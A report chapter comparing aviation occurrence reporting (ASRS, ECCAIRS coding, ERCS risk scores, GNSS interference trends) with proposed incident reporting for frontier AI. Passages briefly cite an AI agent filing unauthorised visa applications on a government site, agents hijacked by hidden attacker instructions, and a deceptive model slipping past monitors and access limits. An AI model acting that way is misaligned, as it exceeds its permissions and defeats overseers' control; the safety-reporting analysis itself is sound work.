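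### Who could play NASA's part

No AI body yet combines NASA's technical knowledge and neutrality with a binding promise from the regulator to leave reporters' identities alone.

SAFE, the Linux Foundation's proposed exchange, comes from a working group of an industry alliance. Accascina supports it but objects that its member organisations would control it, with governments and standards bodies attending as "non-controlling observers" and no public institution taking NASA's place. He suggests that the OECD, the United Nations and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, help shape the categories and distribute the lessons, without access to confidential reports or a veto. That would give SAFE more legitimacy, but there would still be no neutral body to read the reports.

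SAFE also can't offer legal protection on its own. Its members can sign confidentiality agreements, but a court can still order disclosure, and only a regulator or a legislature can waive a penalty. The same reader asked what SAFE could offer companies in place of the immunity pilots receive, and doubted that lawmakers would grant immunity to AI providers after a summer of containment failures. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. That is useful to companies that already want to share, but offers little to a company whose lawyers have advised against reporting.

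In the United States, NIST's AI centre is the closest candidate to run an AI reporting scheme because it already invites voluntary reports. However, it has no equivalent of 14 CFR 91.25, so a developer that reports to NIST has no binding assurance that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general will never use the report. The FAA and NASA opened ASRS eight months after their agreement, but they had to bind only one regulator. An AI scheme would need promises from several, or a federal statute.

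The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which can fine the companies that report. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has no enforcement powers and used to run the aviation repository, might be a better place to keep voluntary reports. It would still need a legal barrier to keep the AI Office out of its files, since both are part of the Commission.

NASA has shown that the arrangement can move to another industry. It runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for US railways on behalf of the Federal Railroad Administration. Agreements between that agency and the rail companies protect reporters from fines and from action against their certificates. They also protect reporters from discipline by their employers, a protection the FAA's circular does not promise. NASA's 2025 filing estimates about 4,000 railway reports a year and a contract cost of roughly $3 million,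 or about $750 per report, compared with $24 for an aviation report. A scheme for frontier AI would probably cost even more per report, because it would receive fewer reports and need analysts who understand how the models work.

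## Describing and scoring events in the same terms

Reports are narratives, and people describe the same kind of event in different words. One captain writes "van on runway, went around", another writes "landing abandoned, vehicle in the way", and a third writes in Portuguese. A search for "runway incursion" finds none of these reports. Before analysts can count or compare events, someone has to describe each one using a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories and values.

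### From a captain's story to a coded record

Article 7(4) of the EU's 2014 regulation requires organisations and authorities to store reports in formats compatible with ECCAIRS and ADREP, ICAO's taxonomy. ECCAIRS uses ADREP, so a record from Lisbon has the same structure as one from Dublin. Every field has a number, such as 390 for the type of event, 121 for the phase of flight and 21 for the make and model of the aircraft. For most fields the coder picks a value from a list, so an analyst can search the records without knowing the language of the original report.

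Annex I of the regulation lists the mandatory fields. Every record needs a headline, filing details, a date, a place, a classification, a narrative, the events and a risk classification. A record that involves an aircraft has 14 more fields, from its registration to whether the weather mattered. Shorter lists cover air traffic control, airports, and damage and injuries. Coders must complete the fields for mandatory reports and should do so as far as possible for voluntary ones.

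Suppose the captain in the Portuguese runway example writes, "On final approach in clear weather, tower told us to go around because a van had entered the runway. We climbed away and landed on the second attempt. No injuries or damage." A coder might turn this into the following record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | Runway incursion by vehicle, go-around |
| Date (UTC) | 01/06/2026 |
| State and location | Portugal; the airport's ICAO code and name |
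| Occurrence class | Not determined, until the authority decides whether it was an aviation serious incident |
| Occurrence category | Runway incursion |
| Event types, in order | Unknown → runway incursion → go-around |
| Aircraft | Airbus A320, Irish registration, turbofan engines |
| Flight phase | Approach |
| Weather relevant | No |
| Damage and injuries | None |
| Risk classification | X3 (worked out below) |

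These entries follow the *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (2022) from the Network of Analysts (NoA), which brings together EASA, the Commission and the national authorities. Under the guidance, headlines leave out the aircraft type and the place, because those have their own fields. Coders list all the relevant events, preferably in the order they happened. In NoA's example, a pilot confuses two call signs, taxis the wrong way and enters a runway, and another aircraft has to go around. An analyst can then search for go-arounds and see what preceded them, or search for confused call signs and see what they led to.

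The captain cannot know why the van was there, so the chain starts with "unknown". Once the airport finds the bush that hid the stop sign, the coder can replace "unknown" and add the category for airport problems alongside runway incursion. NoA wants coders to select every category that applies and warns that a category is not necessarily a cause. If the coder selected only "runway incursion", nobody searching for badly maintained signs would find the event.

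The reporter's description is the captain's own account, and organisations and authorities may remove only personal details from it. The authority writes a separate narrative summarising all the reports of the event, and should put those reports under one file number. The shared number prevents double counting within a single authority, but the Irish and Portuguese authorities could still each open a file on the same van.

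### More complete, but checked by hand

In its 2021 evaluation, the European Commission found that the regulation had made reports about 10% more complete. Its consultants measured how often each mandatory field contained any entry, so a wrong entry counted as much as a right one, and "unknown" presumably did too. The finding is good evidence that people fill in more of the form, but it doesn't show how accurately they do it.

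Analysis of inaccurate data can direct effort to the wrong problem, as EU legislators noted in a recital, so the regulation requires organisations and authorities to check their data. Authorities told the Commission that they did this mostly by hand and worried about the resources it took. Authorities and companies also complained about the extra work of filling in the fields, and some thought that not every field was relevant to everyone who reports. EASA, however, considered all eight groups of common fields relevant, provided that people completed them only where they applied.

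NASA's small team of ASRS analysts probably codes reports more consistently than the staff at thousands of companies and some 30 national authorities who share the work in Europe.

The two systems also record different things. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono et al., 2026) lists the fields of an ASRS record. Besides the flight phase and the weather, an analyst codes when the problem was detected, the contributing factors, the main factor, and human factors such as distraction or a breakdown in communication. Annex I has no separate field for human factors, so an analyst studying why pilots misunderstand clearances would do better with the American records.

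### Coding by machine

Researchers have long tried to use software to read the narratives. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 34 studies. In one, a statistical method that compares how words occur together sorted reports into an existing taxonomy with 44% accuracy. In another, BERT, an early language model from Google, correctly answered about 70% of questions about ASRS reports.

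Two further studies trained neural networks on 27,000 NTSB reports. In *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025), the networks inferred the flight phase with more than 68% accuracy, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven phases. In *Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing* (2025), the networks inferred how badly the aircraft was damaged with 88% to 90% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing among four levels.

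Random guessing is a weak comparison for the damage figure. An event without deaths or serious injuries normally counts as an accident only if the damage was substantial, so "substantial" is probably the right answer for most of these reports, and a program that always gave it could score far above 25%. The flight-phase result is more convincing, but an authority that relied on those classifications would store up to a third of its records under the wrong phase.

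The large language models of 2026 read far better than any of these systems and probably make fewer mistakes. But human coders also disagree, which limits the measured accuracy of any model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study outside aviation, compared how experts and language models labelled texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. The texts in the second group often have no settled answer to score a program against.

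That finding suggests that an authority could have several models code each report, accept the entries they agree on, and send the rest to a person. It could also use the models to check old records. In a sample ASRS record that Mascia and colleagues reproduce, the codes describe a failed flight control computer during the climb, while the narrative describes a warning about the wing's slats during the approach to landing. A program that compared the codes with the text could have flagged the mismatch, whoever introduced it.

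Models also need supervision to keep to the permitted values. When Mascia and colleagues asked language models to invent hazard scenarios in the ASRS format, some outputs omitted required fields or contained values that were not permitted. Putting a few examples in the prompt improved validity by about 52%. According to *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), classifying a report does not necessarily identify the safety concepts in it or how one led to another, both of which NoA's chain of events requires.

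### Scoring how close an event came to disaster

Two runway incursions can have identical codes even if one was far more dangerous, so the EU also requires a risk score. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* sets out the method, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), which has applied since January 2021. Some companies already had their own methods, and the EU's implementing rules on EUR-Lex define one that came from an airline working group.

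A scorer rates an event by the worst accident likely to have followed and how close the event came to it, regardless of the actual outcome.

To answer the first, she chooses the most likely type of accident from ten "key risk areas", such as airborne collision, fire or leaving the runway. For the van, it is a collision on the runway. She then estimates how many people could have died. This depends mainly on the size of the aircraft, so a jet with room for more than 100 passengers goes in the top band even if it was half empty. A table converts the two answers into a letter:

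- X for more than 100 possible deaths
- S for 20 to 100
- M for 2 to 19
- I for one
- E for injuries only

The letter A means that no accident was likely. An A320 could carry well over 100 passengers, so the van scores X.

The second question is about the barriers between an ordinary flight and an accident. ERCS has eight, each with a weight. The scorer identifies the barrier that stopped the event, then judges which of the later ones would still have worked. Earlier barriers score nothing because they had already failed. If the tower had a working alarm for vehicles on the runway but the controller saw the van first, the alarm counts as a later barrier that would still have worked.

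| Barrier | Weight | Judgement for the van | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Failed: a bush hid the stop sign | 0 |
| 2. Tactical planning | 2 | Failed (assumed): the plan did not keep the van away | 0 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures, processes | 3 | Failed: the van entered without permission | 0 |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | Stopped: the controller ordered a go-around | 2 |
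| 5. Warning systems | 3 | Remaining: the alarm was working | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Remaining (assumed): the pilots would have seen the van | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | Failed (assumed): nothing would have softened a collision | 0 |
| 8. Low-energy occurrence | 1 | Not applicable to runway collisions | 0 |

The points add up to 6. The regulation converts this sum into a score from 0 (no barrier left) to 9. A sum of 5 or 6 gives 3, so the event scores X3. This puts it in yellow, or "elevated risk", on a scale of green, yellow and red, although nobody was hurt.

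Small changes in judgement can change the score a lot. If the alarm had been out of order, the sum would be 3 and the score X2, which is red. If the scorer thought luck might have kept the van clear of the wheels, the sum would be 7 and the score X4. If the pilots had spotted the van themselves at the last moment, late recovery would be the stopping barrier and the score would be X1. Careful analysts could reasonably disagree about the alarm or the luck. In March 2022, more than a year after ERCS took effect, the entry for the risk score in NoA's guidance was still blank.

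Each score also has a numerical value, so that analysts can add scores together. X5 is worth 10, and the value rises tenfold with each step closer to the accident, so X3 is worth 1,000 and X2 is worth 10,000. At the same distance, S is worth half as much as X, M a tenth, I a hundredth and E a thousandth. The same van in front of a four-seat aeroplane would score M3, which is worth 100.

Suppose a country has 21 runway incursions in a year, 20 scored X4 and one scored X2. It also has 200 cases of aircraft leaving the runway, all scored S5 and worth 5 points each. The incursions total 12,000 points and the other cases 1,000, so the authority would look at the incursions first even though they are about a tenth as common. The scheme is meant to do this, whereas a simple count would put the other cases first. But 10,000 of the 12,000 points come from a single event. If another analyst had found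 that an alarm was working and scored that event X3, the incursions would have totaled 3,000.

The regulation does not explain how the European Commission arrived at the weights or the tenfold steps. They are best treated as a convention for ranking events, since a score of 1,000 does not correspond to any measured chance of a crash. The convention is still useful because everyone applies it.

### Several labels for one AI incident

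The AI field has several competing ways to describe incidents. The case of the Anthropic model that filed incomplete visa applications on a real government website shows how much they differ.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system itself. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that involves actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The visa applications would probably count as a hazard.

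The AI Incident Database has a broader definition. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) defines an incident there as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated, so the visa case might qualify. The database calls harms that have not yet occurred "issues". Under the US federal guidance, the visa case seems to be a control incident. A state or company that counted "AI incidents" could include or exclude it, depending on which definition it used.

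Editors of the AI Incident Database can also classify incidents with more detailed taxonomies. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, focuses on the harm and who suffered it. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for, which techniques it used and what went wrong technically. It separates known causes from potential ones, much as ERCS separates known from assumed barriers. This distinction matters even more for the database than for aviation, because the database relies on news stories.

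Its editors decide by hand which reports describe the same incident. In the data that Russo and colleagues used, 3,805 reports described 815 incidents. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline said that 54 workers had received treatment and another that 24 had gone to hospital. Russo and colleagues tested software that ranks existing incidents by how similar they are in meaning to a new report. Using the full description as well as the title improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points on average. This is a reason to require a full narrative from developers rather than the short statement that California's form asks for.

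The database also has a category for variants, which are events whose causes, harms and systems are similar to those of an incident already recorded. Incident reporting for frontier AI needs a category like this, because thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day.

The federal definitions are the narrowest tool of the three. They help a company decide whether an event was a control incident or a control near miss, but they don't provide a set of fields for describing it. Two companies could both report a control near miss and give an analyst nothing else to compare.

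### What would replace flight phases and barriers

The flight phase is useful because every flight goes through much the same sequence, and coders agree on where a flight begins and ends. In NoA's guidance, a flight begins when someone boards intending to fly and ends when everyone has left the aircraft. An AI agent's work has no such standard structure. It may last for seconds or days, and one agent can start others.

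Two fields could serve a similar purpose. One would record whether the model was being trained, tested, used inside the company or used by customers. The other would record the step at which the task went wrong, such as interpreting the instructions, using a tool or meeting an obstacle. The visa case would be recorded under obstacles, because the trouble began when the practice form failed to load. If incidents at several companies began in the same way, developers would know to test what their agents do when a tool breaks.

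The equivalent of the aircraft's make and model would be the exact version of the AI model, together with the tools and permissions it had. The permissions matter as much as the version, because a model that can only write text is far less dangerous than the same model with access to a company's passwords. A product name would not be enough, because developers replace models within months and sometimes change one without renaming it.

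Most ERCS barriers have a rough counterpart for AI agents. Training a model to stay within its task counts as design, and limits on its access count as procedures. A person or a second model that watches the agent provides situational awareness. Automatic alerts are warning systems, and cancelling the agent's passwords is late recovery. In the visa case, nothing inside the company seems to have stopped the applications. They had no effect because the department did not process them, and the closest ERCS barrier to this is protections. That barrier has a weight of 1, so the barrier score would be 1, one step from the worst.

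The letter is much harder to choose. In aviation, the number of people aboard is known and there are few ways they can die. An analyst who considers only the visa forms would choose E, the lowest letter that still counts, and score the event E1, worth 100. One who thinks the same behaviour could have reached a hospital's systems might choose M, making the event worth 10,000. Under ERCS, the letter should reflect the worst *likely* outcome, but analysts have little basis for deciding what is likely because so few serious AI accidents are on record.

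Adding up barrier scores also works best when the barriers fail for different reasons. A bush that hides a sign doesn't affect the alarm in the tower, but a model that deceives its developer might get past the human monitor, the automatic alert and the access limits together. The sum would then make the system look safer than it was.

### Whether to wait for better categories

There is a good case for waiting to adopt a detailed taxonomy. Early categories shape what people notice, and coders tend to force new events into existing ones. NoA tells coders to use "other" only as an exception, which is reasonable after decades of accident investigation, but in AI "other" might be the largest category. The federal decision to classify an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions as "instructed" also separated hijacked agents from straying ones before anyone knew whether they fail for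 the same reasons. And if experts agree only 60% of the time on difficult texts, a detailed taxonomy of poorly understood events would produce data that looks precise but mostly reflects who did the coding.

People usually come to understand failures by comparing them, which requires at least a few common fields. The EU's scheme was unfinished when its current aviation reporting rules took effect in November 2015. The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) did not apply until 2021, and the Network of Analysts (NoA) issued its guidance on the mandatory fields in 2022. The EU also let the Commission update the list of mandatory fields in the light of experience.

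Early coding mistakes are easy to correct if the original account survives, especially when there are few records. Recoding more than two million European reports by hand would be impractical. The widest count of publicly documented cases of unauthorised actions by AI agents is somewhere above 80, and one analyst could recode them all in about two weeks at an hour each.

The case is therefore stronger for adopting a rough shared form now and leaving the risk score until later. The form could be shorter than Annex I: when the event began and when someone noticed it, the model version, its tools and permissions, the stage and step, the chain of events, what stopped it, and the outcome. Each report would also need an unedited description, as in ECCAIRS, so that analysts can recode the event when the categories change. "What stopped it" may be the most useful field to borrow from ERCS. Developers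 can fill it in without agreeing on any weights, and after some years their answers would show which barriers hold and which fail together.

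## Turning pooled reports into trends

An analyst can learn what went wrong from a single report, but has to count reports to find out whether a hazard is growing. The count depends on both how many events happen and how willing people are to report them.

### Reports, events and exposure

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a country has 1,000 runway incursions in a year and people report 20% of them, so the authority receives 200 reports. The authority then visits airports to encourage reporting. The next year there are 800 incursions and people report 30% of them, so the authority receives 240 reports. Reports have risen by 20% even though incursions have fallen by 20%.

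The authority sees only that reports rose from 200 to 240. It would also have received 240 reports if incursions had risen to 1,200 and people had kept reporting 20% of them. It therefore cannot tell from the totals whether safety improved or got worse.

Because traffic changes, report counts need to be divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which events could happen, to give a rate. If a country's flights fell from 500,000 to 400,000 while the number of reports stayed the same, the rate of reports per flight would rise by 25%.

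| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 500,000 | 400,000 | −20% |
| Incursions | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Incursions per 1,000 flights | 2.0 | 2.0 | none |
| Share reported | 20% | 30% | +50% |
| Reports | 200 | 240 | +20% |
| Reports per 1,000 flights | 0.4 | 0.6 | +50% |

Incursions fell only because there were fewer flights, and the risk per flight did not change. But the authority knows only the numbers of flights and reports, so it would calculate that incursions per flight had risen by half. Dividing reports by flights corrects for the change in traffic but not for the change in reporting.

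The measure of exposure should also match the type of incident. Runway incursions happen around take-off and landing, so analysts should divide them by the number of take-offs and landings. Turbulence can strike at any point in a flight, so flight hours suit it better. A long-haul airline would look worse than a short-haul one on turbulence per flight only because its flights are longer.

NASA warns users of the ASRS database not to infer from its counts how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and NASA can't know how many events go unreported. The counts do set a minimum, so if 50 records describe crews misreading the same kind of sign, and the crews are right, it has happened at least 50 times. Analysts also select which reports to publish, so the number of records on a subject changes with how interesting they find it.

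A raw count of reports can be a misleading measure of safety. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, but this 39% drop doesn't mean flying became 39% safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet.

### Why Europe's rising rate is hard to read

Reports in the European Central Repository (ECR) rose from 15 per 1,000 airport movements (take-offs and landings) in 2016 to 20 in 2019, according to EASA. The number of reports grew by about 45% in those years, while traffic grew by only 8%. Traffic collapsed in 2020 but reports fell less steeply, so the rate jumped to 30. It reached 35 in 2024.

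Pandemic flying had its own hazards, such as out-of-practice pilots and aircraft that had stood unused for months. But staff with fewer flights to handle may also have had more time to write reports. The rate has stayed above 30 since traffic began to recover, which suggests a lasting change in reporting habits more than a temporary rise in danger.

EASA welcomes more reporting because a large number of reports can be a sign of a good safety culture. That is a reasonable reading of these figures, but it makes the reporting rate almost useless as a warning of rising danger, because the rate would also have risen if European flying had become somewhat more dangerous since 2016.

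The reports and the traffic figure used to calculate the rate don't quite match either. EASA's traffic figure counts air transport flights under instrument flight rules at larger airports, and at smaller airports that volunteer their data. The reports come from a wider range of aviation, so if private pilots reported more, the rate would rise without any change in airliner incidents.

The coding of the records also affects the trend. Between 2019 and 2024, reports from aircraft operators almost doubled, those from airports more than doubled, and those from air traffic control providers fell by 4%. But in the years to 2021, 13% to 20% of reports did not name the type of organisation that sent them, and that share has since dropped below 10%. Some of the growth in reports from aircraft operators and airports may therefore come from coders filling in a field they used to leave blank. Similarly,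 the European Commission found that the 2016 peak in aviation serious incidents came from changes in how people classified events.

EASA responds by relying mostly on events that are hard to hide. Most chapters of its Annual Safety Review use only accidents, and those on large commercial aeroplanes, helicopters and drones also include serious incidents. Nearly every airline accident comes to light, so the reported share stays close to 100% and a change in the count reflects a change in the number of accidents. But accidents are few, and small numbers bring their own problems. EASA uses the full pool of reports mainly to find out which hazards exist and which might lead to the worst accidents.

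### From the pool to the European plan

The EU does this work through two groups of experts and a yearly planning cycle. One group, the Network of Analysts (NoA), wrote the coding guidance and combines data from different countries. It began as a voluntary network in 2011, and the 2014 regulation gave it a legal basis. As of 2021, it met twice a year.

EASA also set up Collaborative Analysis Groups that involve the industry. Each covers one part of aviation and meets up to three times a year. In 2021 there were six: commercial aeroplanes, general aviation, balloons, air traffic management, airports with ground handling, and human factors. Their members study the available data in depth, look for emerging problems, and check whether earlier safety measures worked.

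These groups start from the Annual Safety Review, in which EASA publishes the year's statistics and identifies possible new safety issues and risks that seem to be increasing. The two sets of experts then assess these issues and risks using what they know from their own organisations. For example, an airline's safety manager can point out that a rise in one type of report followed a change in the company's reporting form.

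Issues that pass this review go into a safety risk portfolio, which lists known safety issues and the kinds of accident each could lead to. The portfolio is now the third volume of the European Plan for Aviation Safety, and the second volume lists the actions EASA and others will take on the issues. An appendix links each issue to its actions, so anyone can check whether there is a measure against a known hazard.

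EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* (2026) contains 129 actions. EASA and its partners completed 31 in 2025, and the new edition adds 15, of which 12 are tasks to write or revise rules. It also adds two safety issues: fires in parts of the aircraft that the crew can't reach in flight, and synthetic jet fuel that does not meet its specification. Airlines still use little synthetic fuel, so there can be few reports about it. Experts presumably added the fuel issue because of what could happen, and a ranking by number of reports would have missed it.

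EASA also ranks types of accident by adding up ERCS risk scores, but the ranking rests on incomplete data. National authorities have had to score their records since January 2023. Of about 690,000 records from 2023 and 2024, only 46% had a score and 28% had both a score and the type of accident. Another 13% were marked "pending", and one member state accounted for 83,512 of those 87,391 records. If that state's airspace or fleet differs much from the average, the European ranking could change once the state completes those records.

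### Little time left for analysis

The process assumes that national authorities have studied their own reports first. The authorities told the European Commission, for its 2021 evaluation, that processing reports left them little time to study them. The evaluation linked the limited number of corrective and preventive actions that member states had taken to this workload and to the regulation's failure to define "analysis".

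The same evaluation estimated that national authorities' yearly costs under the regulation rose from about €2 million in 2014 to almost €8 million in 2019. It put the extra work at an average of three full-time staff per country, who had to handle several thousand reports a year between them.

The breakdown of costs does not necessarily contradict the complaint. Collecting and processing reports accounted for 47%, and the other 53% covered information exchange, analysis and dissemination together, so the share spent on analysis alone is unclear. The balance was clearer at EASA, where 63% of the added cost went on collecting and processing reports and 16% on analysis, exchange and dissemination combined.

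At the European Commission's industry workshop, fewer than half of the participants said that their analyses had led to corrective or preventive action, although almost all used them in other ways, such as training staff.

The situation has since improved. After its 2024 inspections, EASA reported that many states had set up working functions for reporting and analysing occurrences, which it called a noticeable achievement. Coordination between aviation authorities, accident investigators and the military remained weak, which matters for the hazard that has grown fastest in recent years.

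### Following one hazard: satellite navigation

Aircraft find their position using signals from satellites such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS). Interference with these signals has increased sharply since February 2022, particularly near conflict zones. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the aircraft loses its satellite position, and the crew usually notices at once. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the aircraft shows the wrong position, sometimes without warning. Spoofing can also trigger a false terrain alarm, and a crew that obeys it may climb suddenly through other traffic.

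EASA published its first safety bulletin on the subject on 17 March 2022, within weeks of the increase, and has revised it several times since, most recently on 3 July 2026. The latest revision followed an analysis of recent occurrences and adds standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference (EASA, 2026). In the bulletin, EASA advises airlines to train crews to recognise the symptoms and cross-check their position by other means, and asks air traffic control providers to keep the older ground-based radio beacons working.

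Warnings alone did not reduce the interference. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses measurements from aircraft of more than 300 operators and reports 28.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 30.9 in 2022, 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, so growth may have slowed, although IATA expects that late data could raise the figure.

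In June 2025, after a workshop in May, EASA and IATA published a joint plan to reduce the risks of GNSS interference. Airport Industry-News' *EASA publishes plan to mitigate risks posed by GNSS interference* lists better information gathering as the first of the plan's four areas. In March 2026, EASA and Eurocontrol followed with an action plan of short-, mid- and longer-term measures. By the end of July, they had discussed it at a workshop with more than 100 experts, according to EASA's *Protecting the backbone of aviation*.

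*EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference* (Papageorgiou, 2026) reported that EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, conceded when the plan appeared that short-term steps such as raising pilots' awareness had contained the threat so far but that more had to be done. The pool worked well as a source of advice to pilots but could do much less about the cause. According to IATA, military forces are the main source of deliberate interference, and no aviation authority can order a foreign army to switch off a transmitter.

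### Five measures of the same problem

The published figures on interference grew at very different speeds. Those in the table are all based on IATA data. Agence Europe's *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risk of interference* gives the rise in signal losses, and AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives the rises in reported events. The changes in the rates are calculated from the yearly values above.

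| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPS signal losses, number | 2021 to 2024 | +220% |
| GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights | 2021 to 2024 | +100% |
| GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights | 2023 to 2025 | +43% |
| Jamming, reported events | 2023 to 2025 | +67% |
| Spoofing, reported events | 2023 to 2025 | +193% |

Between 2021 and 2024 the number of signal losses rose by 220%, but the rate per flight only doubled. If both figures come from the same programme, it must have covered about 60% more flights in 2024 than in 2021, so part of the 220% reflects the programme's growth. A news report that quoted only the 220% would exaggerate how much more often a given flight lost its signal.

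Reports of jamming also grew faster than the recorded rate of signal loss. More traffic, greater crew awareness and more airlines contributing reports could each explain some of the difference. IATA was still developing a comparable recorded measure for spoofing.

Europe's count of spoofing is even harder to interpret. The RNT Foundation campaigns for more robust navigation systems. Its *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which draws on an Aviation Week article, gives an EASA figure of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also repeats an estimate that spoofing happens 50 times more often than people report it. That multiplier is not a measurement, but if it were right, there would have been about 300,000 events, of which people reported 2%. If the share reported then rose to 3%, the count would reach about 9,000 with no increase in spoofing.

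The proportion of spoofing that happens during approach is probably more reliable than the total. It would be accurate if crews were as likely to report spoofing during approach as at cruising altitude. But they may well be more likely to report it during approach, because a false position is more frightening close to the ground. If so, the true proportion is below a quarter.

### Measuring jamming without reports

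EASA no longer depends on reports to see the trend in jamming. Most airliners automatically broadcast their position, with a number from 0 to 11 for how precise it is. At 11 the true position lies within 7.5 metres of the broadcast one, and at 0 the uncertainty exceeds 20 nautical miles. EASA uses 7 as the boundary between good and bad values.

Each day, EASA divides the number of aircraft that lose precision in a region by the total there. If 600 aircraft cross a region and 90 of them lose precision, the rate is 15%. An aircraft counts only if it had sent a good signal for long enough earlier in the flight, which helps exclude aircraft with faulty equipment. Several aircraft must also have the problem in the same area. EASA then averages the daily rates over seven and thirty days to distinguish persistent interference from short bursts. On 25 November 2026, the Ankara region ranked first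 on both the weekly and monthly lists. The Emirates region ranked second on the weekly list but did not appear on the monthly one, which would fit a sudden recent outbreak.

Spoofing needs a different test, because an aircraft with a spoofed receiver can broadcast a false position with a high confidence rating. EASA looks for pairs of positions so far apart that the aircraft could not have flown between them in the time available. It also checks both kinds of interference against occurrence reports. The automatic method has gaps too, because an aircraft that stops broadcasting its position can't send a bad value, and IATA lists that loss as one possible effect of interference.

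Once EASA had this measure, the Network of Analysts changed its advice on reporting. It concluded that reports of harmless jamming added little or nothing to what the broadcasts already showed, while processing them had become a burden for companies and authorities. Airlines may now handle jamming that had no effect on safety internally instead of reporting it. Air traffic control providers may combine many such events into one report that gives the duration and lists the affected aircraft. Both must still report anything that affected safety, such as a diversion or a false terrain alarm. The analysts also want a report of every spoofing event, because spoofing still produces new effects.

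Letting airlines stop reporting jamming seems a good use of analysts' limited time, and it responds directly to the Commission's finding about their workload. But it also breaks the trend, because jamming reports in the ECR will fall as airlines stop reporting, even if jamming does not. Someone who studies the records in 2030 without knowing about the guidance could mistake the drop for a real decline in jamming. The guidance advises companies to tell their authority when they stop reporting, which would let a careful analyst find the break. The ECR would be easier to use if it recorded such changes next to the data.

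### Joining reports to recorded flights

Jamming is an unusually easy case because the evidence is in a public broadcast. For most hazards, the equivalent evidence is in onboard recorders, which store values such as speed, altitude and engine settings throughout each flight. Airlines routinely analyse these recordings, and both Europe and the United States run programmes that combine them with reports.

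EASA's Data4Safety programme includes national authorities, airlines, airports, air traffic organisations and staff representatives. It aims to combine occurrence reports with flight recordings, air traffic data and weather data, and the Commission also expects ECCAIRS 2 to feed into it. In the foreword to the 2025 safety review, Guillermet gave the example of comparing cybersecurity events with safety events to see whether an attack on a ground system coincided with problems in flight. EASA made big data a strategic priority in its 2026 plan, but there is still little public evidence of what Data4Safety has found.

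The FAA's older programme is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which began in 2007. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the data on behalf of the FAA and the industry, including flight recordings and staff reports from participating airlines. A joint FAA and industry board oversees the work. Airlines can compare their own results with the combined figures without seeing a named competitor's results.

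Suppose a recorder programme shows that aircraft were too fast at 1,000 feet in 30 of every 1,000 landings on one runway, compared with 8 on similar runways. The comparison is sound because the recorders captured every landing, including those whose pilots noticed nothing wrong. The recordings do not explain the difference, but three pilots' reports might, by describing how controllers there ask crews to keep their speed up so that more aircraft can land. Nobody could tell from the reports alone whether fast approaches were more common on that runway than on others.

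Recorders also miss hazards outside the aircraft's own systems. When the van drove onto the Portuguese runway, the jet's recorder would have shown the go-around but not the van. A mechanic who almost fits the wrong part leaves no trace in any recording. Analysts also have to decide in advance what counts as an event, such as a speed above a certain limit, so reports are much better than recordings for discovering a kind of problem that nobody has thought of.

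The two sources together can answer the question at the start of this section. If recorders show 1,000 fast approaches in one year and analysts can match 200 of them to reports, people reported 20%. If recorders show 800 the next year and analysts match 240, the share has risen to 30%, so the extra reports came from better reporting. These shares apply only to fast approaches, because people may report other events, such as runway incursions, much more readily.

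Matching reports to recordings also conflicts with de-identification. Connecting a pilot's account to the right recording requires the date and flight, which could identify the pilot. NASA deletes these details, so nobody can match an ASRS report to its flight afterwards. An organisation that wants to do both must match the records before removing the details, and therefore briefly hold the most sensitive data. This is a strong reason to give the task to a trusted body outside the regulator.

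### What frontier developers would have to count

Frontier developers can log what an AI agent does at each step, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. They could use these logs to count common, harmless failures, such as an agent trying to open a website that its instructions prohibit, much as EASA counts jammed aircraft. They could then save written reports for incidents that caused harm or involved new behaviour.

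A rate also needs a measure of exposure, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The number of tasks is the simplest choice, but a task may take ten seconds or three days. Hours of agent activity would account better for this difference, and it would make sense to count hours with access to the internet or passwords separately. Companies may regard these totals as commercially sensitive, but a trusted recipient could collect the exact figures and publish only combined rates, as ASIAS does for airlines.

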